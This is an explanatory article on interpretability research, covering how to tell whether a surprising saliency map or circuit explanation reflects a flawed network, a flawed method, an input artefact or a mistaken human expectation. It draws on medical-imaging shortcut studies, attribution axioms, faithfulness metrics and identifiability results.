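# Telling apart a faulty explanation from a faulty model in interpretability research

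## Why a surprising explanation has more than one possible cause

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies what neural networks base their outputs on. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples, compares its outputs with the right answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Nobody writes down the rule the network learns, and reading the weights one by one reveals almost nothing. Researchers therefore use explanation methods, which take a trained network, and usually an input, and produce a claim about what the network computes or relies on. When the claim surprises people, it is unclear whether the network is faulty, the method is faulty or the people are mistaken.

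Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and it does well on new scans. An engineer then computes a saliency map, which scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the output and shows high scores in bright colours. The lungs are dark, and the brightest patch is on the hospital's watermark in the corner. The network may be basing its diagnosis on the watermark, but the same map has three other possible causes.

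### Four causes of one picture

The network may really use the watermark. A corner mark can predict disease if it identifies the hospital and disease rates differ between hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (The AUC is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) They also trained a network to identify the hospital. It classified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images correctly, and its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. A feature like this, which correlates with the right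 answer in the training data but isn't a sound reason for it, is called a shortcut.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes a case almost identical to the opening example. Saliency maps for COVID-19 classifiers often highlighted laterality markers, which distinguish the left side of the body from the right. Swapping these markers between positive and negative scans changed the output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. This confirmed that the classifiers relied on the markers, which the maps alone could not establish.

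Even when an explanation correctly shows that a network relies on a watermark in the corner of an image, readers can easily infer too much from it. Zech and colleagues divided each NIH image into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A network that exploits the hospital's identity might therefore give much the same score with the corner blacked out, and cropping the watermarks would not fix the problem.

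Alternatively, the explanation method may be at fault. Some methods highlight edges whatever the network does, so they would highlight a watermark, which is a patch of sharp, high-contrast edges, for almost any network. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) describe guided backpropagation, a method once popular for its crisp pictures, as close to an edge detector. A method can also miss pixels that mattered. Many saliency methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly. Once the network's output has levelled off, the gradient can be near zero even for a pixel that determined the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats this problem, called saturation, as one of several that arise when people use a method to answer a question it wasn't designed to answer.

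The test inputs may also create an artefact. Many explanation methods, and most checks on them, alter the input and watch the output. If the engineer paints a black box over the watermark and the pneumonia score drops, the network may have lost a cue, or it may be reacting to a black box unlike anything in its training data. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how large this effect can be in a breast MRI classifier. They deleted image patches in order of saliency and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. A good saliency map should make it fall faster than random deletion does, giving a smaller area under the confidence curve. When they painted patches in a value far outside the range of real scans, random order scored 0.355, almost the same as the two best methods (0.346 and 0.347). When they used the same network and maps but removed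 patches inside the network's own computation, random order scored 0.512 and both methods scored 0.336. The mechanism is general, but the size of the effect may not carry over, because this was one classifier of modest accuracy (57% over three classes).

Finally, the network may be sound and the human expectation wrong. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which the paper's method also highlights the leaf underneath. Someone who expects only the butterfly to be highlighted will call that an error, but an object's surroundings can be valid evidence of what it is. Similarly, it makes sense for a network that must judge whether the heart is on the usual side of the chest to use the corner mark that distinguishes left from right.

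An unexpected cue can be hard to tell apart from a shortcut. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to associate portable scanners with pneumonia, since staff use them for patients too unstable to be taken to the radiology department. That association might hold across many hospitals but would still be of little use to a doctor, who already knows that the patient could not be moved. Whether to call the network flawed depends on what the hospital wanted it for.

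This difficulty has been documented since at least 2017, when Sundararajan and colleagues looked for a way to measure whether attribution methods work. One option was to scramble the highest-scoring pixels and measure the drop in the output, but the scrambled images are unnatural. Another was to measure how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person drew around the object, but that assumes the network should use only the pixels in the box. They report that no empirical evaluation they could think of could distinguish between artefacts of altering the data, a faulty network and a faulty attribution method. They instead proposed axioms, which are conditions that any attribution method should meet.

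When an explanation differs greatly from what a viewer expected, the method may have failed or it may have exposed a real bug. Mucsányi and colleagues write that there is "no way to tell these two scenarios apart from a single visual ...", because the viewer sees the image and the map but not what the network did. There is usually no correct explanation to compare the map with either, since having one would make the method unnecessary.

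Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, include the user among the possible causes of a failed explanation. They hold that an explanation succeeds only if the model predicts accurately, the explainer is faithful to the model and addresses the user's needs, and the user understands the result. They attribute misleading and contradictory explanations to the system, and explanations in the wrong format, counterintuitive explanations and biased inferences to the user's side. They note that a counterintuitive explanation need not be a failure, since it can lead to a repair or to new knowledge. They also count methods with a closed-form formula, including gradient-based ones, as faithful by design. This is hard to accept, because computing a formula correctly is no evidence that it answers the user's question, as the saturated gradient shows. Their advice to check faithfulness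 first is sound, although they admit that the notion remains elusive.

### Methods that look inside the network

A saliency map is one kind of feature attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution using a network F, an input x with n features, and a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of a signal (often a black image). The attribution is a list of n numbers, each giving one feature's contribution to F(x) relative to the baseline. The features are pixels in an image or words in a text. Attribution methods relate a network's input to its output and leave out most of the computation in between.

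Other methods examine the computation between a network's input and its output. A network works in layers, each computing new values from those of earlier layers. The values it computes for a given input are its activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) surveys research into which internal parts of a network are causally responsible for a behaviour.

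A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. To learn whether the pneumonia network registers where a scan comes from, researchers could record its activations on a few thousand scans and train a probe to identify the hospital. Success would show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, stresses that a good predictor need not correspond to a variable that the network uses.

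Individual activations are hard to read, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. From a list of activations a, it computes a longer list h = ReLU(Ea + b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and then rebuilds the original as â = Dh + c. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

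‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁

so that the rebuilt activations stay close to the originals while h has few large entries. The hope is that each entry of h will stand for something a person can name, such as lettering in the corner of an image. Nothing in the formula guarantees it. If a search through the dictionary turns up no entry for the watermark, the network may have no such feature, but Lamsiyah and colleagues list other suspects: the choice of activations, the constraints on the dictionary, the SAE's training data and the encoding procedure.

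A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that is hypothesised to carry out a particular behaviour. For example, a researcher might propose that certain neurons in an early layer detect the watermark, and that a few in a later layer use their signal to raise the pneumonia score.

Hypotheses like that need to be tested with an intervention, which means deliberately changing an input or an activation and observing the output. Ablation removes a part's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input, and according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), most methods for finding circuits rely on it. It is called interchange intervention when it is used to test a proposed algorithm. Cirillo and colleagues applied patching to a network that names sounds. They ran the network on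 the sound of a vacuum cleaner and stored the activations, then ran it on the sound of rain and replaced one module's activation in the first block of layers with the stored one. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer, as it also did when they made the same swap in the second or third block.

This is better evidence than a picture, but all four causes remain possible. A patched activation can put the network into a state that no natural input would produce, which is the same problem as the black box over the watermark, but inside the network. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists assumptions that such studies rely on, often without stating them. Researchers who use activation patching assume that the patch does not activate a normally dormant parallel circuit. Those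 who use SAEs assume that the dictionary recovers the network's own features rather than an arbitrary rotation of them.

### Why a reassuring map is ambiguous too

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as independent of whether the network is right and whether the explanation is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they understood the network well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation.

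Usefulness does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the network's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the highlighted content words more and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflect how the network reached its answer. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on a prediction of reoffending.

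Crossing the state of the network with the faithfulness of the method gives four situations:

| | Faithful method | Unfaithful method |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound network** | The map highlights the lungs and rightly reassures. It alarms if the network uses a good cue that the viewer did not expect. | The map highlights a watermark that has no effect on the output, or highlights the lungs by luck. |
| **Flawed network** | The map highlights the watermark and rightly alarms. It reassures if the shortcut lies inside the chest. | The map highlights the lungs and hides the shortcut, or alarms by highlighting the wrong thing. |

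Both kinds of map appear in all four cells. The columns are a simplification, since Jacovi and Goldberg regard faithfulness as a matter of degree because any explanation simpler than the network leaves something out. People tend to forget the cell in which a faithful map makes a flawed network look sound. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. A perfectly faithful map of that network would highlight the chest, as the viewer hopes.

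Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured how much reassurance such a map should give. They trained two networks on NIH scans and ran them on scans from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, which gave 303,768 decisions for each network. They scored each map by dividing the share of the attribution that falls on the chest by the share of the image that the chest takes up. For one of the networks, a DenseNet-121, the median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and false positive findings. Using the score to tell the two apart at the NIH gave an AUC of 0.484, no better than guessing, while using the network's confidence gave 0.646. In Hanoi the score's AUC was higher, at 0.618, but still below the 0.685 for confidence.

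In a network of this design, the full map, summed over the image, equals the evidence behind the output up to a constant factor, so an unfaithful method is not the obvious cause here. A confident false positive rests on strong evidence for the disease, and that evidence lies in the chest, as it does in a real case. The study covers wrong decisions in general, which need not come from shortcuts, and some of the NIH "errors" were probably correct findings that noisy labels had missed. Even so, the study gives little support for trusting a finding because the heatmap looks right.

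### How far a flag should move one's opinion

A surprising map is evidence of a shortcut, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. Say that 10% of networks of this kind rely on a watermark. Say also that the method flags the watermark in 80% of the networks that rely on it (the hit rate) and in 20% of those that do not (the false alarm rate). These figures are invented for the arithmetic. Then

P(shortcut given a flag) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%.

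The flag triples the chance of a shortcut, but more than two flags in three are still false. Sound networks outnumber flawed ones nine to one, so even a modest false alarm rate produces more false flags than true ones. If the false alarm rate falls to 2%, the chance of a shortcut after a flag rises to 0.08 / 0.098, or about 82%. If the method flags the watermark equally often in sound and flawed networks, the chance stays at 10% with or without a flag, so the map gives the engineer no evidence about a shortcut, however striking it looks. With the original rates, the absence of a flag lowers the chance from 10% to about 3%.

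The hit and error rates of real explanation methods can vary with the form of the shortcut and the place where the method is used. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) reports that attributions often detect the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so the hit rate depends on the form of the shortcut. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, maps more concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Hanoi, and an error detector that used the maps and was tuned at the NIH performed worse in Hanoi.

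Different kinds of evidence inform different parts of the calculation. Facts about the training data can change the starting figure. If the hospitals' pneumonia rates differ so widely that half of such networks would pick up the watermark, the original flag means an 80% chance instead of 31%. Researchers can count hits and false alarms directly by training networks on a planted shortcut, so that they know the right answer in advance. They can also check for false alarms by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones. If a method draws the same picture for the randomised network, that picture does not reflect anything the network learned. An axiom can rule out one way of misreporting, but it does not measure the hit rate or the false-alarm rate. Interventions and predictions about behaviour supply further evidence with their own error rates, and the 31% then becomes the new starting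 figure. A second test as good as the first would raise it to 64% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, which cannot be assumed for two saliency methods built on the same gradient. The calculation does not address the fourth cause, because it gives the chance that the network relies on the watermark, and whether the network should do so is a medical question.

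## What axioms and faithfulness scores settle about feature attributions

If an attribution method were provably always correct, a bright watermark on a saliency map would mean that the network uses the watermark. Sundararajan and colleagues pursued this kind of guarantee by proposing axioms for attribution methods. They showed that popular methods broke at least one axiom, and designed a method that satisfied them all. Other researchers have tried to measure faithfulness by altering inputs and scoring how well an attribution matches the network's response. Both approaches expose some faulty methods, but neither can single out the correct attribution, largely because "how much did this feature contribute?" has several reasonable meanings.

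### The axioms and integrated gradients

Under the sensitivity axiom, if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates this axiom. For example, suppose a network with a single input x computes f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from f(0) = 0 to f(2) = 1, so x must receive a non-zero attribution. But f is flat above x = 1, so its gradient at x = 2 is zero, and the gradient method gives x zero attribution. Because the formula describes the network completely, the fault must lie with the method.

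Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input must receive the same attributions. Training can produce different weights that compute the same function, and Sundararajan and colleagues see no reason for the explanation to change with the weights. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, avoid the problem of flat regions by using large steps from a baseline instead of the gradient at one point. They work backwards through the layers, but the chain rule does not hold for large steps, so their attributions can depend on how the network is built.

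Completeness requires the attributions to add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the input x and the baseline x′. Linearity requires the attributions for a network that computes aF₁ + bF₂ to equal a times those for F₁ plus b times those for F₂. Another axiom, often called dummy, requires an attribution of zero for any feature that never affects the output.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues designed to meet these conditions, follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

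IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example above, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance from 0 to 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output. For a real network, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral.

The result still depends on the baseline. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that with a black baseline the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel. The black feathers in a photograph of a blackbird therefore get a score of zero, even if the network relies on them. X-rays have a similar problem. Air-filled lungs look dark and corner markings are usually white, so a black baseline shrinks the scores of the lungs but not those of the markings. The attributions still sum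 to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline.

### Two principled methods, one known function

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are another way to divide credit among features. The method switches features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. Like integrated gradients, it satisfies all the axioms above.

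Suppose F(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients uses the straight line from the baseline to the input. Along that line x₁ is always the smaller value, so only the gradient with respect to x₁ is non-zero, and the attribution is (1, 0). Shapley values switch the features from baseline to input one at a time and average over both orders. The first switch leaves the output at 0, and the second raises it to 1. Each feature goes second in one of the two orders, so the attribution is (1/2, 1/2).

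The function is completely known, so learning more about it can't settle this disagreement. If the question is which feature was holding the output down, the answer is x₁, since raising x₂ further wouldn't change the output. If the question is which features the output needed, the answer is both, since resetting either to 0 would return the output to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues gave this example themselves and called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They also objected on practical grounds to Shapley values, which take a lot of computation and require running the network on mixtures of input and baseline that may look nothing like its training data.

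The gap between integrated gradients and Shapley values can be much wider. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, consider the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with both features moving from 0 to 2. Integrated gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the credit, while Shapley values split it equally. Disagreement between two methods about a network therefore doesn't show that either is broken.

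To narrow the choice, Sundararajan and colleagues turned to path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. They offered a proof that only the straight line always treats interchangeable features equally. Lerma and Lucas (2021) found a counterexample in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*. Their rule follows the straight line whenever two interchangeable features have equal values in both the input and the baseline, and a bent path otherwise. The symmetry axiom requires equal treatment only when those values are equal, so the bent paths never violate it. Lerma and Lucas admitted that their rule was artificial and saw no reason to give up straight lines.

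Another part of the proof relied on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project. The theorem assumes that costs never fall when a participant demands more, but a network's output can fall when a feature rises. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this difference makes the uniqueness claim false, because attributions computed along paths that double back on themselves also satisfy the axioms. They repaired the result by adding an axiom that no feature may receive a negative attribution if moving features towards their input values never lowers the output. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved that only integrated gradients satisfies each of several other sets of axioms. One set requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. They still think it unlikely that there is a single best method.

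Even a valid uniqueness proof would be only as persuasive as its axioms, and researchers disagree about those. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness and sensitivity as too restrictive and keeps only linearity, building attributions from very simple functions that are easy to explain. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, accept the axioms as sanity checks but object that they don't define a correct explanation. Their view seems right, since checking an axiom can expose an error, such as the saturated gradient's, but a method that passes can still be wrong in many other ways.

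### Different behaviours behind the same attribution

Completeness itself can hide what a user wants to know. Compare three functions of one feature, with baseline 0 and input 1:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 3x up to x = 1/2, and 2 − x after that
- h(x) = 2x up to x = 1/2, and 1 after that

All three functions rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any complete method must give x an attribution of 1. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises f, lowers g and leaves h unchanged, so taking the positive attribution as a reason to increase x would be correct only for f.

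*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) turns this problem into a general result. It covers every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values. The class of possible networks must be rich enough to contain functions that differ near the input and compensate elsewhere, as neural networks easily do. The baseline must also lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, to leave room for that compensation. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because one can put the same bends into a single term of a sum.

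Under these conditions, attributions are no better than random guessing for determining how a network behaves near an input. Suppose two networks share an attribution but only one has a given behaviour. Any rule based only on the attribution must return "yes" equally often for both. Its lowest hit rate over all networks with the behaviour therefore can't exceed its highest false alarm rate over all networks without it, and a coin toss already makes these two rates equal.

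This is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out every use of attributions. Pairs that share an attribution but behave differently might be rare among trained networks. The theorem rules out a general guarantee about hit rates and false alarm rates, but researchers can still measure both in a particular setting, for instance by planting a known shortcut. Attributions can also be used for other questions, such as how much a function rises in total from baseline to input. In the example, an attribution of 1 gives this correctly for all three functions.

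The plain gradient is not complete, but it distinguishes the three functions, with values of 1, −1 and 0. It is right here because the question is what a small change would do, although it was wrong about the saturated network, where the question was what had produced the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely before choosing a method. Once that is done, running the network many times on altered inputs can work better than a more elaborate attribution.

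### Comparing attributions with human judgement

An attribution can be scored by how much it overlaps with the regions or words that people marked as important. This score tests the attribution method and the network together, because even an accurate attribution can score low if the network relies on something people would ignore.

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a network to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, and it got 65.7% right. When they replaced the questions with empty strings, the network kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, usually with little loss of confidence. For many of these answers, a faithful attribution would give the question little weight, so it would score badly when compared with human annotations, which would mark the question as essential.

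Human expectations about which features matter can mislead even when the network is ideal. Haufe and colleagues describe a case in which X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the quantity to predict and X₂ is independent of Y. The best prediction is X₁ + X₂, which recovers Y exactly because adding X₂ cancels the disturbance in X₁. In their medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good network may use age to correct the reading. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might reject this sound network because its attribution highlights age.

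Haufe and colleagues count this against the attribution methods, since many users will take a high score to mean that the feature is associated with the disease. But the attribution can still describe the network accurately, because the network does use age in its calculation. The user makes the mistake by concluding from the score that age is associated with the disease.

Stability tests have a similar ambiguity. Researchers change a few words in a sentence without altering its meaning or the network's answer, and treat a large change in the attribution as a fault in the method. Ju and colleagues reply that the network may have reached the same answer through different reasoning. With only two possible answers, even random reasoning will give the same answer half the time.

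### Deletion tests and retraining

Deletion tests, like the one Poolpol and colleagues ran on breast MRI scans, remove the highest-scoring features first and track the model's output, so they need no human judgement. Insertion tests start from a blank input and restore those features first. Both tests have to replace the missing features with something, and an unnatural replacement can distort the result.

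The ranking of attribution methods can also depend heavily on the filler. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) showed this by running deletion tests of more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs, filling the gaps with noise, constant values, shuffled pixels and other substitutes. Insertion tests gave steadier rankings, but 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data. For most fillers, the network confidently assigned a class even to an image made entirely of filler.

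Picard and colleagues proved that the best method depends on the filler even for linear functions, so unnatural images can't be the whole explanation. For 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 2 and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 5, so x₂ seems to matter more. But adding noise to x₁ changes the output twice as much as adding the same amount to x₂. Integrated gradients is among the best methods when the filler is zero, and the plain gradient is among the best when the filler is uniform noise.

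Ju and colleagues used this dependence to make each of three methods score best in turn on a classifier of film reviews. Leave-one-out, which scores each word by deleting it, did best when the test deleted words (0.541, against 0.477 and 0.466 for the others, where higher is better). Marg, which relies on plausible substitutes for words, did best when the test also used such substitutes (0.391, against 0.378 and 0.324). HEDGE, which computes its scores by replacing other words with padding, came last in both tests but did best, with 0.978, when the test used padding to replace the words that each method ranked as unimportant. Ju and colleagues conclude that a deletion test is itself an attribution method, so it measures how closely the tested method agrees with it.

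Retraining can address the problem of unfamiliar inputs. In ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, researchers remove the highest-scoring pixels from the training and test images, train a new network on the altered images and measure the drop in accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, a drop is more likely to reflect missing information than an unfamiliar image.

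However, ROAR tests a different network from the one the attribution describes. Suppose the original pneumonia network identified the hospital from its watermark and the attribution correctly highlighted the watermark. Since most other regions of an X-ray also reveal the hospital, a new network could be just as accurate without the watermark, and ROAR would give the correct attribution a poor score. The new network may also learn to use the shape of the gaps to predict the diagnosis if that shape differs between healthy and sick patients.

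### Three scores that reverse each other

Other scores compare an attribution with the original network's output more directly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse several of them. Write s(x) for the score that the network gives its predicted class, φ for the attribution, and R for the features that the attribution ranks highest. Three common measures are then

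infidelity = average of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

where I is a change to the input drawn from a chosen distribution. Infidelity is low when the attribution accurately predicts the effect of such changes. Sufficiency is low when the chosen features are enough to sustain the output. Comprehensiveness is high when removing them lowers the output a lot.

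Shanklin and colleagues constructed a function of four features, each either on or off, for which these measures contradict each other. The output is 20 with every feature on, and switching off one feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They then scored three attributions of the same output, taking the two highest-ranked features as R and using single-feature switches to compute infidelity:

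| Attribution | Features in R | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one measure. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) perfectly predicts the effect of switching off any single feature, but it has the worst sufficiency of the three because the output is only 1 when just features 1 and 2 are on. That same output gives (2, 1, 4, 3) the best comprehensiveness, because removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2 on.

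Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation is accurate only with respect to some claim, and a list of numbers doesn't specify one. Anyone choosing a measure therefore has to justify it by what the explanation is for.

They illustrate this with the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, listing the main reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a form of Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But if the figure for credit use was wrong,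 correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4, and the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also be misleading. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear on the list. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice can be a reason against a ranking without determining what should replace it.

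### Is the disagreement measurement error?

On a rival view, all these scores are imperfect measurements of a single quantity, just as two thermometers can give different readings of one temperature. If so, researchers should look for the sources of error and build better instruments. The work of Picard and colleagues fits this view well. They wanted a filler that removes information without producing unnatural images, and found that none of the usual fillers does both. They generated a filler image for each network, designed to produce no activation in the network's second-to-last layer, and reported a better balance between the two aims.

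According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular faithfulness scores correlate only weakly, and that the method that ranks highest on one score often ranks lowest on another. The scores could be noisy measurements of one quantity or accurate measurements of different quantities, and the correlations don't show which.

The breast MRI results show that measurement error is part of the problem. But it can't explain the four-feature example, where the scores disagree even though every output is known exactly. A more natural filler also wouldn't settle whether 2x₁ + x₂ depends more on x₁ or on x₂ at (1, 5), because the answer depends on whether one is asking about removing a feature or changing it slightly. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of filler can be a matter of measurement in some settings and of meaning in others.

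This distinction helps when two scores conflict. If both are meant to measure whether the diagnosis would change without the watermark, the conflict points to an artefact in at least one of the tests. If one shows that the watermark alone is enough to produce the diagnosis and the other shows that removing it makes no difference, both may be right, because the network may have a second cue that is also enough.

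## When several explanations fit the same network

Two parts of a network can each be enough on their own to produce its output. Researchers can therefore agree on the question, use an error-free method, and still find several incompatible explanations that pass every test they set.

### What makes an explanation identifiable

In statistics, a model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data. For example, if an experiment measures only the sum a + b, no amount of data will determine a. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied the term to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity.

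The definition became formal in a later paper by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) They describe an interpretability task by three ingredients:

- μ, a distribution of causal questions about the network, such as what it outputs for a given scan, or what it would output if someone set a certain neuron to zero
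- E, the class of admissible explanations, such as all circuits
- D, a measure of the error in an explanation's answer

If q(C) is the true answer to question q for the network C, and Sₑ(q) is the answer that explanation e gives, the expected error of e is

L(e) = average of D(q(C), Sₑ(q)) over questions q drawn from μ

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E minimises L, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore. Changing the set of questions can therefore create or remove identifiability, even if the network's weights stay the same.

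### Two parts that do the same job

Suppose two parts of the pneumonia network, A and B, both output 1 when the watermark is present and 0 when it is not, and the network's output is max(A, B). A researcher tests candidate circuits by setting everything outside the circuit to zero and comparing the result with the full network's output on ordinary scans. The circuit with only A, the circuit with only B, and the circuit with both all have an expected error of zero. Preferring smaller circuits doesn't identify the right one, because it leaves A and B tied and discards the only candidate that includes both parts that carry the signal.

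Ablating one part at a time gives the opposite impression. On a scan with the watermark, setting A to zero leaves the output at max(0, 1) = 1, and the same goes for B. Neither part seems to matter, yet removing both drops the output to 0. Philosophers call this overdetermination: an effect has several causes, each sufficient by itself. (It differs from self-repair, in which a part takes over a job only after another part has gone.)

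These measurements are all correct. Méloux and colleagues point out in *Dead Salmons* that the effect of intervening on a part has one true value, but that this value doesn't determine where the mechanism is. Here, removing A has exactly zero effect, even though A still carries the watermark's signal.

More questions can break the tie. The table compares the network's output on a scan with the watermark with what each explanation predicts, taking "A alone" to mean that B plays no part:

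| Question | Network | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If μ weights the four questions equally, "A alone" and "B alone" each have an expected error of 1/4, while "A and B" has an expected error of 0 and is the unique answer. But if the researcher allows only explanations with a single part, "A alone" and "B alone" tie again at 1/4. Asking every such question is also impractical for larger networks, since 100 parts have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets to ablate.

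### Counting the explanations of a small network

To see how common such ties are, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The two algorithms compute different intermediate values, so examining the neurons might show which one the network uses.

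The team tried the two strategies that researchers use on larger networks. The circuit-first strategy finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets its parts. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of those 85, they listed every reading of its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

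The algorithm-first strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. Researchers test a match with interchange interventions, swapping activations and checking whether each swap changes the output as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. In one study, researchers tested two of 56 formulas equivalent to XOR and found 159 ways of mapping them onto the network with 100% accuracy. These included mappings for both formulas, so the test did not establish which algorithm the network used or where it was located. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the more general point that exact agreement under interventions does not reveal where the network represents each variable of the algorithm.

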